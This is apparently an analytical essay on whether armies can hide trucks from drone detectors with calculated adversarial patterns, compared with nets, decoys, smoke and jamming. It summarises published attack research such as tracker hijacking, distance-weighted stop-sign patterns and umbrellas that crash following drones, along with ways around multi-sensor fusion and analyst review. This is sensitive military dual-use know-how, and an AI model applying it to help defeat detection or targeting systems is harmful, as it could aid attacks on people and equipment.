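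Knowing which public model a captured model was fine-tuned from can help an attacker even when they can't fully work with the captured model. *Smart App Attack* (2022) studied this situation in Android apps containing fine-tuned models that an outsider can access but can't train further. Its method was to identify the public model behind an app, build a similar model, and use that to design adversarial images for the app.

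If an army can read the weights on a captured drone, the black-box problem becomes a white-box one. In the RAND test on small pictures, full knowledge of the model gave an advantage of only ten percentage points over no knowledge, though the gap was much wider in other studies. The army may benefit more from being able to test its designs on the enemy's own detector, which a surrogate does not allow. It can paint a truck, film it from the air in rain and sun, run the footage through the detector and repaint whatever fails. The captured copy also includes any changes made to fit the model onto a small processor, such as lower-precision weights, which a downloaded backbone would lack.

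The best civilian precedent is the attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning to recognise malicious files. It also had a whitelist to stop it from flagging harmless programs. Raff and colleagues recount that outsiders worked out which strings of text the whitelist checked for and added them to malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. They could do this because antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone could get a copy and study it.

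An enemy that captures a drone can take it apart, as an attacker can with software sold to the public. Raff and colleagues think most companies can do without robust models, but they make an exception for products that a motivated opponent can take apart. They considered a robust model one of the few workable remedies for Cylance's antivirus software, and they say it was reportedly part of the fix.

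The comparison makes attacking a drone look easier than it is in one respect. A malicious file reaches the victim's computer exactly as the attacker tested it, while a painted truck looks different in every frame. Cylance's weak point was also a shortcut around the learned model, and exploiting it required no gradients. A captured drone may have shortcuts of its own, such as a rule that makes it ignore small objects or certain labels, and knowing such a rule could help a truck crew more than having the model's weights.

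Several things limit the value of a captured drone. It may be too badly damaged to yield anything. Encryption may keep the model's weights unreadable, although captors could still query the model if the drone works and displays boxes around the objects it detects. The drone's owner may also have switched to a newer model before the captors can paint on a pattern designed to fool the old one.

If engineers update the detector by fine-tuning the same backbone on new pictures, the experiments above suggest that much of the old weakness could survive. Replacing the backbone is safer, but the engineers then have to tune and test the whole detector again.

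### Are spare models worth keeping?

An army that expects to lose drones could prepare spare models. Zhang and colleagues trained such spares, which they call shelved models, on a third of the data each. If an enemy steals the model in use, the army switches to a spare, which the enemy can attack only as a black box.

Whether that pays depends on the chance of theft, q. In RAND's test, each spare kept about 11% accuracy under a black-box attack. The single model trained on everything kept 18%, or 8% if the enemy had its weights, so its expected accuracy under attack is

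8q + 18(1 − q) = 18 − 10q

This drops below 11 only when q is more than 0.7. Shelving therefore helps only if theft is much more likely than not, which fits Zhang and colleagues' advice to consider it only when a white-box attack is highly likely. The calculation is also biased towards shelving, because it assumes that the defender notices the theft at once.

A 70% chance of theft would be alarming for a bomber's targeting computer, but it may be an underestimate for cheap drones that crash behind enemy lines every day. The defender also can't tell which of its missing drones the enemy recovered a readable model from, so it doesn't know when to switch models. It could switch on a fixed schedule instead, but it would then need more models and have even less data for each.

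The RAND figures are inconclusive, however. The spare models under attack were hardly better than chance, and Zhang and colleagues considered even 18% low enough to disrupt operations. The test also used small networks trained from scratch. An army that fine-tunes public backbones needs fewer pictures for each model, and could build its spares on several backbones without splitting its data so thinly. It is hard to predict from Lei and colleagues' results whether an attack on one spare would also work on another, so the army would have to test each pair before relying on it.

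## Does fooling the detector defeat the whole system?

An army with a readable copy of the enemy's detector can check whether its paint fools that detector, but a drone or surveillance system contains much more than a detector. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) points out that how engineers connect an AI component to the rest of a system can give an attacker more or fewer ways to attack.

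Suppose a surveillance drone spends ten seconds filming a painted truck driving along a road. The video goes through six stages before anyone acts on it.

| Stage | What happens | What a hiding attack still has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A camera records the truck | The pattern must fill enough pixels, despite mud, haze and distance |
| Preprocessing | Software shrinks, crops or compresses each frame | The pattern must survive those changes |
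| Detection | A model scores boxes in each frame | The truck's score must stay below the threshold |
| Tracking | Software links detections from successive frames into a path | The truck must produce too few detections to start a track, or too few to keep one going |
| Fusion | Software combines the camera's results with those of other sensors | The other sensors must also find too little |
| Decision | A person or a program acts on the result | Nobody must notice the truck, or the pattern, by other means |

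The patches in the desert Jeep trial probably failed at the first stage, because they were too small for the camera's height. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling each frame, which would strengthen the second stage, and having a person check when the results disagree. A surveillance centre can handle the extra computing, but the cheapest drones may not have the capacity.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

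Zhang and colleagues argue that fooling the detector in most frames is not enough to hide a moving vehicle. If a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, which is better than almost any attack tested outdoors, a detector running at 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They think a clever algorithm could build an accurate track from those detections.

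In a note, they add that the calculation assumes errors are uncorrelated from one frame to the next. That assumption doesn't hold for real video. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than half a metre between frames, so the camera's view of it hardly changes. If the pattern fails in one frame, it will probably fail in the next.

Tests on stop signs show how strongly failures cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed doctored signs from the side of a road at various distances. One sign escaped the detector YOLOv5 in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 metres, but in none at 5 to 15 metres. (At the longer distance, the detector also missed a plain sign in 48% of frames.)

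For the truck, ten seconds of video contain 300 frames. The table shows three ways a pattern could fail in 1% of frames on average.

| How failures occur | Passes with no detection at all | What usually happens in the other passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 5% | A few isolated detections |
| In blocks of one second | 90% | 30 detections in a row |
| For a whole pass or not at all | 99% | 300 detections in a row |

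Every row averages three detections per pass, but the chance of escaping detection completely ranges from 5% to 99%. Zhang and colleagues' figure applies to the first row, and real video is probably closer to the second or third.

### Starting and ending a track

The best row for the truck's crew depends on the tracking software. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the kind commonly used in self-driving cars. This software predicts where each object will be in the next frame from its last position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the nearest matching detection. To filter out errors, it starts a track only after several detections in a row and deletes one only after a long run of misses. The settings cited for 30 frames a second are six detections to start a track and 60 misses to delete it.

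With those settings, isolated detections are harmless to the truck. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a detection, the chance of six in a row is one in a trillion. Failures in one-second blocks would start a track in about 10% of passes. Independent failures would therefore be the best case for the crew, although they looked like the worst case in the table.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on software that can link detections 3.3 seconds apart, during which the truck travels about 46 metres. That seems feasible on an empty road. It would be much harder in a busy scene with frequent false alarms, because the software would have many ways to link detections incorrectly.

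If the system is already tracking a truck, the pattern has to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row before the track lapses. Jia and colleagues calculated that this requires a success rate of over 98%, since an attack that failed once in every 60 frames would never break the track, and they said that no existing attack came close. But their figure assumes that the failures are spread out. A pattern that works in only 60% of frames overall may still work for two seconds without a break at the right distance, which is long enough for the system to lose the truck.

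The tracker's settings matter just as much. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested settings from Apollo, self-driving software made by the Chinese company Baidu. Those settings delete a track after six misses. If a pattern fools the detector in 90% of frames and failures are independent, the chance of six misses in a row is 53%, while the chance of 60 in a row is 0.2%.

Jia and colleagues also found a way to exploit the tracker. Their attack, which they call tracker hijacking, erases the box around a car and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the track keeps drifting in that direction for up to 60 frames, and the tracker starts a new track for the real car only after six new detections.

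In tests on 20 driving videos, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames it worked almost every time, while an attack that simply erased the car worked at most about 25% of the time. Hiding an object is therefore not always the most efficient way to defeat a tracker.

A truck crew would find this hard to copy. The researchers picked the 20 videos by hand from a random sample of 100, altered the frames digitally and calculated a new pattern for each frame they attacked. They expected the method to work with printed patches but left testing this for later. A painted pattern would also stay in view after the first three frames, and might keep producing false boxes that lead the software back to the truck.

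### Stop signs in simulated traffic

Researchers have tested complete systems most thoroughly in driving, although even there they started late. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving cars. Only about a quarter of the evaluations it counted measured what the car would do, and only 7% of those for camera-based object detection did. In a survey of drone security, by contrast, almost all the attack studies tested the whole system.

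Shen and colleagues then tested three well-known stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator, under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. All three did well against the detector alone. Two never made the car cross the stop line, and the third succeeded only at 10 miles an hour. In most runs, the tracker had picked up the sign before the attack took effect and kept tracking it until the car stopped.

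Wang, Luo and colleagues got a similar result with five pairings of attack and detector at 25 to 35 miles an hour. The cars never crossed the line, even though one attack had a success rate of 71% against the detector YOLOv2.

The 71% figure greatly overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over distances from 4 to 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres YOLOv2 couldn't detect an unaltered sign either. An unaltered sign would have scored about 66% by the same measure.

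They then redesigned the attacks around the car's decision. A car has to detect the sign before it reaches its minimum braking distance, so the new patterns concentrated on distances beyond that point. They also corrected how often the calculation used each size of sign. A sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so for a car moving at a steady speed

number of frames at size s ∝ 1/s²

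The camera records about four times as many frames with the sign close to 20 pixels wide as with it close to 40. Earlier attacks gave all sizes equal weight.

With both changes, the car crossed the line in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. Against YOLOv5, the rate was 80% at 30 miles an hour and 100% at 35. At 25, it stayed at zero until the researchers also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which raised it to 10%. A faster car has to begin braking further away, where the sign looks small and the attack works best.

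The first results were therefore evidence that badly aimed attacks fail, but they did not prove that the rest of the system offers reliable protection. An army could use the same approach against a drone flying towards a truck by focusing on the distances at which the drone has to choose a target. But it would need to know those distances, and it might not have the access to the detector that Wang, Luo and colleagues had when they designed their patterns.

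Their simulation also treated missed detections as independent, deleting detections at random to match the detection rate measured at each distance. This makes long runs of misses rarer than in real video, so the simulation may understate how often a track would lapse.

### Four cars on a rooftop

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the commercial systems in four popular cars by driving them past doctored stop signs and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park. The patterns on the signs came from three published attacks, each designed on two surrogate models. The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, three times each.

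The car displayed the correct sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. The attack worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The attack's overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% for transfer between models in the original papers.

The all-or-nothing results are further evidence that failures are correlated. If each run had independently had a 6.7% chance of success, the six successes would probably have been spread over several combinations. An army that found the right pattern for one type of drone might be able to rely on it, but most patterns would probably be useless.

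The researchers suggest that memory explains much of the cars' resistance. To test for memory, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work all the way along the road, whereas a fake sign has to work only once.

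They put this into a formula. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and let f₁ to f_m be the attack's success rates in them. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

chance of creating a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of creating one is 97%. The researchers applied the formula to two attacks from the same earlier paper, both designed without access to the target, and got a success rate of 12% for the hiding attack and 64% for the fake-sign attack.

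Multiplying the rates assumes that the stretches are independent. If all five succeeded or failed together, the chances of hiding and of faking would both be 50%. The gap between the two is therefore probably real but smaller than the formula gives.

Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted every attack, while the car that was fooled by two of them stored stop signs. The simpler explanation is that most of the patterns didn't transfer to the cars' models. The test conditions also made the attacks harder, because the cars approached at 5 miles an hour from about 50 metres away and had more than 20 seconds to detect each sign.

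A car can safely store a stop sign's position because the sign doesn't move. Similarly, one good detection could put a parked truck on an enemy's map for hours. A moving truck soon leaves its last known position, so the enemy has to find it again.

Most of this evidence on tracking and stop signs comes from overlapping teams. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote all four studies, so they are not fully independent.

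### Can an attack fool several sensors at once?

Zhang and colleagues' surveillance scenario includes radar and radio receivers, which paint does not affect. The researchers wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) undermines the assumption that an attacker can't target every sensor on a self-driving car at once. It describes an attack on a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) using a single 3D-printed object. An object's shape affects both the camera's picture and the pattern of laser reflections, so one calculation can search for a shape that misleads both. Cao and colleagues report that the attack also transferred between different fusion algorithms. But the same object might not fool radar, and it can't stop a radio from transmitting.

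A crew could use a different method for each sensor. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, placing metal reflectors about a foot wide on vehicles cut a radar detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. The crew could counter the third sensor by keeping its radio off. A serious drawback of reflectors is that they appear as bright spots in a radar image, which may prompt the enemy to send a camera.

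The benefit of these measures depends on how the software combines the sensors' results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera detects an unprotected truck 70% of the time, the radar 60% and the radio receiver 30%, each independently of the others. The paint cuts the camera's rate to 10%, the reflectors cut the radar's to 30% and radio silence cuts the receiver's to zero.

| What the crew does | Found if any one sensor is enough | Found if two sensors must agree |
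|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 56% |
| Paint only | 75% | 23% |
| Paint, reflectors and radio silence | 37% | 3% |

A system that reports a target whenever any sensor detects one is much harder to hide from, but it passes on every sensor's false alarms. Requiring a majority of sensors to agree filters out most of those, but it makes paint that fools only one sensor much more effective.

Sensors can also fail together without any attacker, because a situation that is unusual for one sensor may be unusual for the others too. Zhang and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had lidar, radar and a camera. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing, and the camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect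 her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed.

But their own account suggests that the software's handling of the data was at least as much to blame as the sensors. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its label for the woman at least six times. Each time it discarded her previous positions, and whenever it labelled her "other", it treated her as standing still. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

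Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend software that keeps a list of every object around it and matches new detections to that list, whatever their labels. If the software has no such list, an attacker might stop it from tracking a truck without hiding the truck, by using a pattern that makes the label flicker between "truck", "building" and "car".

### What can a human reviewer catch?

Reviewers in the same scenario check only what the software flags. To catch hidden trucks, they would also need to check some of the unflagged video.

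Suppose a truck that the detector misses appears in ten clips. Analysts open a random 2% of the clips without detections, and they spot the truck in 80% of the clips they open that show it. Their chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰, or about 15%. Random checks therefore offer little protection against one valuable truck, but they are more useful against an army that paints the pattern on hundreds of trucks, because analysts need to find only one to learn about it.

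Analysts could improve their odds by choosing clips less randomly, for example by starting where radar and camera disagree or where a track ends in the middle of an open road. Zhang and colleagues similarly want people to watch for patterns in the software's failures. The National Academies suggest adding monitors that check an AI component's performance while it runs. Such a monitor can easily detect a flood of false alarms, but it may be unable to distinguish a road with a hidden truck from an empty one.

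### A cheap drone with one camera

Besides using extra sensors, surveillance systems can look at a target more than once. If paint hides a truck from aircraft on 90% of passes and each pass is independent, the truck has only a 12% chance of escaping detection on all of 20 passes. Passes from different directions are more independent than repeated passes along the same line.

A cheap attack drone that searches for targets on its own has a camera as its only sensor and perhaps a few seconds over the road. It has fewer other stages that can make up for the detector's mistake, so a pattern that fools the detector is much more likely to save the truck. Zhang and colleagues' scenario is close to the hardest case for an adversarial attack, and their conclusions apply less well to this kind of drone.

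If a pilot has already locked the drone onto the truck, the attack has to defeat the tracker instead of the detector. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is working on tests of whole military systems, but civilian researchers have already attacked complete drones. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a patterned umbrella against consumer drones that follow a person. Such a drone compares each new frame with a stored picture of its target and draws a box around the best match. It keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. The umbrella makes the software draw a smaller box, so the drone flies closer, until it crashes or someone can catch it with a net gun.

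The umbrella worked on every flight against a drone the team built around a tracking model it knew fully. The team also captured or crashed commercial drones without access to their software, in tests on two DJI models and one from HoverAir. These flight tests are stronger evidence than a test of a detector alone, because the drone's movements changed what its camera recorded next.

Results on recorded video were more mixed. By a strict measure, the calculated pattern succeeded 54% of the time on the model it was designed for, while an umbrella printed with a photograph of the person being followed succeeded 36% of the time with no adversarial calculation. With an unfamiliar person and place, the photograph succeeded 13% of the time and the calculated pattern 34%. Patterns transferred poorly between models. The main design succeeded 4% of the time when transferred, and an alternative that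 happened to look like a standing person succeeded 13% of the time.

Xie and colleagues also tested software that looks for inconsistent tracking. One check raised the alarm in 61% of cases, but in only 3% after the team redesigned the pattern to avoid it. Another still caught the redesigned pattern 52% of the time, but it also raised the alarm for a plain umbrella 66% of the time, so its operators would have trouble telling which alarms were attacks.

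The umbrella would not protect a truck, because an attack drone is supposed to get closer. The pattern would have to push the box off the truck altogether. Xie and colleagues chose a different goal partly because an operator can reselect a lost target. A drone that has lost its radio link has no operator to do this, so a crew that could break the lock might gain more against a jammed drone than against one with a working link.

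Timing is another difficulty. The person under the umbrella opens it after the drone has stored a picture of its target. Paint already on a truck when the pilot locks on becomes part of that picture, and a bold pattern may even make the truck easier to follow. The crew would need something to unfold after the lock, and would have to unfold it early. Xie and colleagues mainly studied drones within 20 metres of their target, a distance that an attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 0.7 seconds.

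## Are smoke, nets, decoys and jamming cheaper?

A truck crew can protect itself from drones by driving under a net, hiding in smoke, parking near a dummy truck or switching on a jammer, none of which requires fooling any software. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that such methods are usually the better choice, but comparing prices can't settle the question, because each method interferes with something different.

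| Method | What it interferes with | Does it work against a human pilot? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net over a road | The drone's flight path | Yes | Until something tears it |
| Smoke | The camera's view | Yes | Minutes |
| Decoy | The choice of target | Yes, if it looks real enough | Until a strike destroys it |
| Jamming | The radio link or satellite navigation | Yes, if the pilot steers by radio | Until the enemy finds the antenna or a way round the jamming |
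| Calculated pattern | Image-recognition software | No | Until the software learns the pattern |

A fairer measure than the price of the equipment is what it costs to prevent one hit. If a method costs C for each trip a truck makes, and cuts the chance of a hit on that trip from h₀ to h₁, then

cost per prevented hit = C / (h₀ − h₁)

By this measure, a cheap method that rarely works can cost more than an expensive one that usually does.

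### Nets by the kilometre

Ukraine has been covering its front-line roads with nets since April 2025. The total passed 2,200 kilometres in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (UNN, 2026). The nets are meant to catch FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera. A regional official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front* (2026) put the price in Kherson region at roughly $40,000 per kilometre. Russian forces use 2,500 to 2,700 drones there every week.

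Nets also need constant repair. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* that crews covered 125 kilometres of road with new nets in February 2026 and restored 55 kilometres of existing structures. The government had set aside an extra 1.6 billion hryvnias for nets, or about $35 million at the exchange rate of November 2026. At the Kherson price, this would pay for about 880 kilometres if no nets needed repair.

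There is less evidence of how well the nets work. A Ukrainian army spokesperson quoted in Meduza's *Lines of defense* (2025) said successful attacks on netted routes drop "significantly", but gave no figure. DW reports that nets often deflect or slow small drones but can't stop heavy ones, and that they trap wildlife.

Netting 20 kilometres of road costs $800,000. Suppose 200 vehicles use the road every day for six months, making about 36,000 trips. The net then costs about $22 per trip. If it halves the chance of a hit on each trip from 1% to 0.5%, each prevented hit costs about $4,400, or $8,900 if repairs double the total cost. Either is a good price for saving a truck, even before counting the people in it.

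On a quiet road with ten vehicles a day, the same net would cost about $89,000 per prevented hit, so nets suit busy supply routes. They don't protect a vehicle that has to leave the road, but paint would, if it works.

### What the enemy wastes on a decoy

A decoy can justify its cost by drawing fire. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian military spokesman, said in Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M* that a dummy vehicle that can drive costs $10,000 to $25,000, while Russia spends up to $4 million to launch one Iskander missile. A $4 million missile costs at least 160 times as much as the decoy it destroys.

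The same decoy is much less cost-effective against a cheap weapon. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* cites estimates for Russia's Shahed-type long-range drones ranging from $20,000 to $30,000 at the low end to about $80,000 at the high end. A $25,000 dummy may therefore cost as much as the drone that hits it, and small FPV drones are far cheaper.

But decoys can be cheap too. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) describes volunteers in western Ukraine who built dummy Stugna anti-tank missile launchers, at first from metal, plastic drainage pipes and wood. The early ones cost about $100 each, and the price fell to $30 as production grew. The volunteers sent about 200 to the front.

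Ihnat argued that money matters less than the fact that every decoy hit uses up an enemy weapon and spares real equipment and people. If the enemy can't tell one real launcher from three decoys, a single strike has a 25% chance of hitting the real one. Three of the most expensive decoys cost $75,000, very little to protect a launcher worth millions.

Ukraine's decoys for the Patriot, an American air defence system, are the best-documented example. In Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, two US air defence officers write that crews make them from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. Both sides rely on cheap reconnaissance drones because expensive ones don't survive. The cheap drones' video is poor, and jamming degrades it further, so a decoy only has to look right in a blurry picture from high up. A team stays nearby to move the pieces, and after a strike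 it tends to the wreckage as if it were real. This makes the decoy more convincing, but it puts soldiers beside something the enemy is meant to attack.

Russia claimed to have destroyed as many as ten Patriot systems when Ukraine had received only seven batteries. The officers take this as proof that the decoys work, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Russian officials may have exaggerated or counted single launchers as whole systems. Still, decoys have probably helped Ukraine keep Patriots in action for more than three years against an enemy that badly wants to destroy them.

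Inflatable decoys are also easy to pack away. *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes replicas by Viktor Talanov, who used to design hot-air balloons and bouncy castles. They cost a fraction of what the real systems do. Even a drone operator who correctly suspects a decoy then has to doubt the real launchers too.

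A calculated pattern could make a drone that searches for targets on its own more likely to select a decoy. The two officers argue that weapons with automatic target recognition increase the need for decoys that are merely good enough. A flat board with the right pattern might be enough to fool software, but a $30 fake launcher made of drainpipes may fool people too.

### Smoke and thermal covers

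Smoke stops light on its way from the truck to the camera. For an even cloud, the share that gets through is

T = e^(−kcL)

where c is the concentration of the smoke, L is the thickness of the cloud and k measures how strongly the smoke absorbs and scatters light of a given wavelength. If ten metres of smoke lets through 10% of the light, twenty metres lets through 1%. The value of k can be much lower for heat radiation than for visible light, so a heat camera may see through a cloud that blinds an ordinary one. Armies use special smoke mixtures to block both.

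Smoke has an advantage over any painted pattern against cameras it can block, because engineers can train a detector to recognise a pattern but not to recover an image that never reached the camera. Smoke works equally well against a pilot, a detector and the software that holds a lock on the target in the last seconds of flight.

Smoke also clears in minutes, and a moving truck soon drives out of it. The cloud gives away the truck's rough position and may block the driver's view. Meduza notes that smoke also interferes with the laser weapons that several countries are developing against drones. Smoke suits a short dash across a bridge better than a daily 20-kilometre supply run. Reliable public prices per protected vehicle in Ukraine are hard to find, but smoke that the crew must replace after every trip could easily cost more over a month than a coat of paint.

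Soldiers need a different kind of cover against thermal cameras. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes Russian soldiers who creep forward under thermal sheeting in groups of two to five. They use handles to hold the sheeting away from their bodies, presumably so that it doesn't warm up. Because the soldiers can see little more than their own feet, a commander watching through a drone guides them by radio.

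Cheaper thermal suits may do more harm than good. Russian soldiers can buy them online for as little as $47, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Russia’s $47 Anti-Drone Gear Makes Its Troops More Visible, Not Less*, but the suits' effectiveness is doubtful. One expert quoted in the article says that soldiers need to cover their whole bodies. Conventional camouflage can also make its user more conspicuous when it fails.

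### How jamming encouraged autonomy

A jammer drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. Spoofing sends false satellite signals to steer the drone off course, and CSIS counts it among Ukraine's relatively low-cost defences against Shaheds. Neither method changes the drone's camera images or how its onboard software processes them.

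Meduza reports that commercial quadcopters were easy to jam in the first year of the full-scale war because they used a standard frequency. Within months, operators had new firmware that let them switch frequencies. Drones immune to radio jamming soon followed. Some trailed a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and others used machine vision.

A rough calculation shows why machine vision was attractive. Assume that a drone costs $500 and hits its target 15% of the time under jamming. Each hit then costs about $3,300. The cheapest guidance module mentioned earlier adds $150, raising the drone's cost to $650. If the success rate rises to 75%, the middle of the range in the CSIS interviews, each hit costs about $870. A drone maker gains more from onboard vision when jamming is more effective.

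This is also why an army with a cheap jammer could sensibly use patterns too. The jammer would cut off the pilot, and the pattern could then mislead the software that takes over, unless the pilot had already locked the drone onto the truck.

Jamming also has drawbacks besides the price of a jammer. Meduza notes that it disrupts friendly drones, and that the enemy can easily find and destroy a transmitting antenna. Watling reports that Russian forces increasingly use drones to search for Ukrainian jamming positions, which they then attack with artillery, glide bombs and fibre-optic drones. Paint doesn't create this danger because it emits no signal. But even a jammer that no longer stops every drone forces the enemy to buy technology to get round it, which Meduza says makes drones much more expensive to produce.

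### Marines under a cardboard box

People can also fool a detector by behaving in ways its designers didn't expect. The best-known military example comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Engineers trained it for six days on Marines walking in front of it, and on the seventh day they challenged the Marines to touch the robot without being detected.

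The robot failed to detect any of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. If the robot had a 50% chance of detecting each Marine independently, the chance of it missing all eight would be only 0.4%.

None of these tricks was an adversarial example, because nobody calculated an input to fool the model. The Marines' movements were out of distribution, since the system had learned what a walking person looks like from training data that included no somersaults. Their method cost almost nothing and needed no access to the model's weights. But the Marines had spent six days walking in front of the system, so they could guess what its training data lacked, which a truck crew can't know about an enemy drone.

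The test is poor evidence about detectors in 2026. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that it didn't reflect what AI could do even in 2023. A detector trained on a much wider range of pictures may well recognise a somersaulting person, and engineers can easily add a few hundred pictures of walking boxes to the training data. Most human guards would also have been suspicious of a box with people giggling inside. But the test shows that an attacker should try simple tricks before paying for a gradient-based attack.

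### Did crude methods beat a calculated attack?

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two approaches, although with sound instead of pictures. In their scenario, the American side intercepts enemy radio messages and uses software to identify the speaker. The enemy alters its recorded messages before sending them, but keeps them understandable to the intended listener.

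Researchers tested four alterations on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. One, an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed, adds calculated static too faint for a person to notice. The other three were adding ordinary static, making the recording quieter and lowering its sampling rate, the number of times per second the sound is measured.

| What the sender does | Speakers identified correctly | Loss (percentage points) |
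|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | – |
| Makes the recording quieter | 75% | 7 |
| Uses the calculated attack | 70% | 12 |
| Adds ordinary static | 56% | 26 |
| Lowers the sampling rate | 32% | 50 |

Lowering the sampling rate did about four times as much damage as the calculated attack. A reduction of just 10% hurt the software badly, and people couldn't hear the difference. On these figures, an enemy would have no good reason to use a gradient-based attack instead.

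Carlini and Wagner built their attack to fool software that turns speech into text, but the RAND team used it against software that identifies speakers, so this was not the best-case scenario for the attacker that Zhang and colleagues describe. The attack worked perfectly in RAND's tests when used for its intended purpose. In one clip, a person hears "we plan on retreating" while the software writes "continue forward". The table therefore compares crude methods with a calculated attack designed for a different kind of model.

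The researchers cite an existing, better-aimed attack called FAKEBOB, which targets speaker identification and needs only query access. It succeeded 34% to 68% of the time when transferred to other models, and 70% to 100% when played through the air. But those tests generally took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. When the RAND team sent clips over a real radio, ordinary static was enough to stop the transcription software from working, whether or not the clips had been altered.

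The calculated attack had the advantage of being much harder to distinguish in a statistical plot of the recordings. All three crude methods formed clearly separate groups there, so a defender with enough normal recordings could spot the tampering. There is also a simple defence against the most effective crude method, which is to convert all recordings to the same low sampling rate before analysing them.

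The team's radar experiment shows that ordinary methods can fail too. Corner reflectors are metal shapes that send a radar signal straight back to its source, and one a foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. In the simulation, placing one on each vehicle cut the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, but scattering them at random left it at 57%. The reflectors evidently worked by obscuring the vehicles rather than by distracting the detector.

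The researchers then retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, and its precision recovered to 56%. Retraining undid nearly all the damage because the pictures still showed enough of each vehicle to recognise. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, could hide a vehicle completely, but they didn't test this. A method that destroys the information in the picture should stay effective longer than one that only makes the software misread it, whether or not it was designed using gradients.

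### What does a calculated pattern cost?

The best reply to the argument from price is that an army pays for the design only once. After that, each truck needs little more than paint and an afternoon's work. If F is the cost of designing and testing the pattern, n is the number of trucks and m is the cost of painting each one, then

cost per truck = F/n + m

Suppose, again with invented figures, that F is $500,000 and m is $200. An army with 100 trucks pays $5,200 per truck, while an army with 10,000 pays $250. If the paint lasts for 50 trips, the larger army pays $5 per trip, less than a quarter of the price of the net.

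The cost per prevented hit depends on whether the pattern works. Suppose a working pattern cuts the chance of a hit from 1% to 0.4%, and a failed one makes no difference.

| Chance that the pattern works | Cost per prevented hit, 10,000 trucks | Cost per prevented hit, 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $9,300 | $193,000 |
| 19% | $4,400 | $91,000 |
| 50% | $1,700 | $35,000 |

For the larger army, paint matches the busy-road net when the pattern has a 19% chance of working. Paint might be worth buying even at 9%, the chance in the earlier example without a captured drone. But if a failed pattern makes trucks more conspicuous, paint could increase hits on average. The smaller army would do better to buy nets.

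Methods used together bring less benefit than the sum of their separate effects. If a net has already halved the chance of a hit to 0.5%, the same paint prevents half as many hits, so it costs twice as much per hit prevented. Nets or smoke may also hide part of the pattern from the camera. Paint helps most where the other methods are missing, such as on tracks without nets.

AI coding tools have very probably reduced the work of designing an attack since 2022, although there seems to be no published measurement of how much. They are good at writing and debugging this kind of program. The computation needed was already small. The audio attack in the RAND study took about one minute of computation for each second of sound. The researchers also reproduced many published attacks, though some didn't work, and they suspected that certain papers had reported only their best examples.

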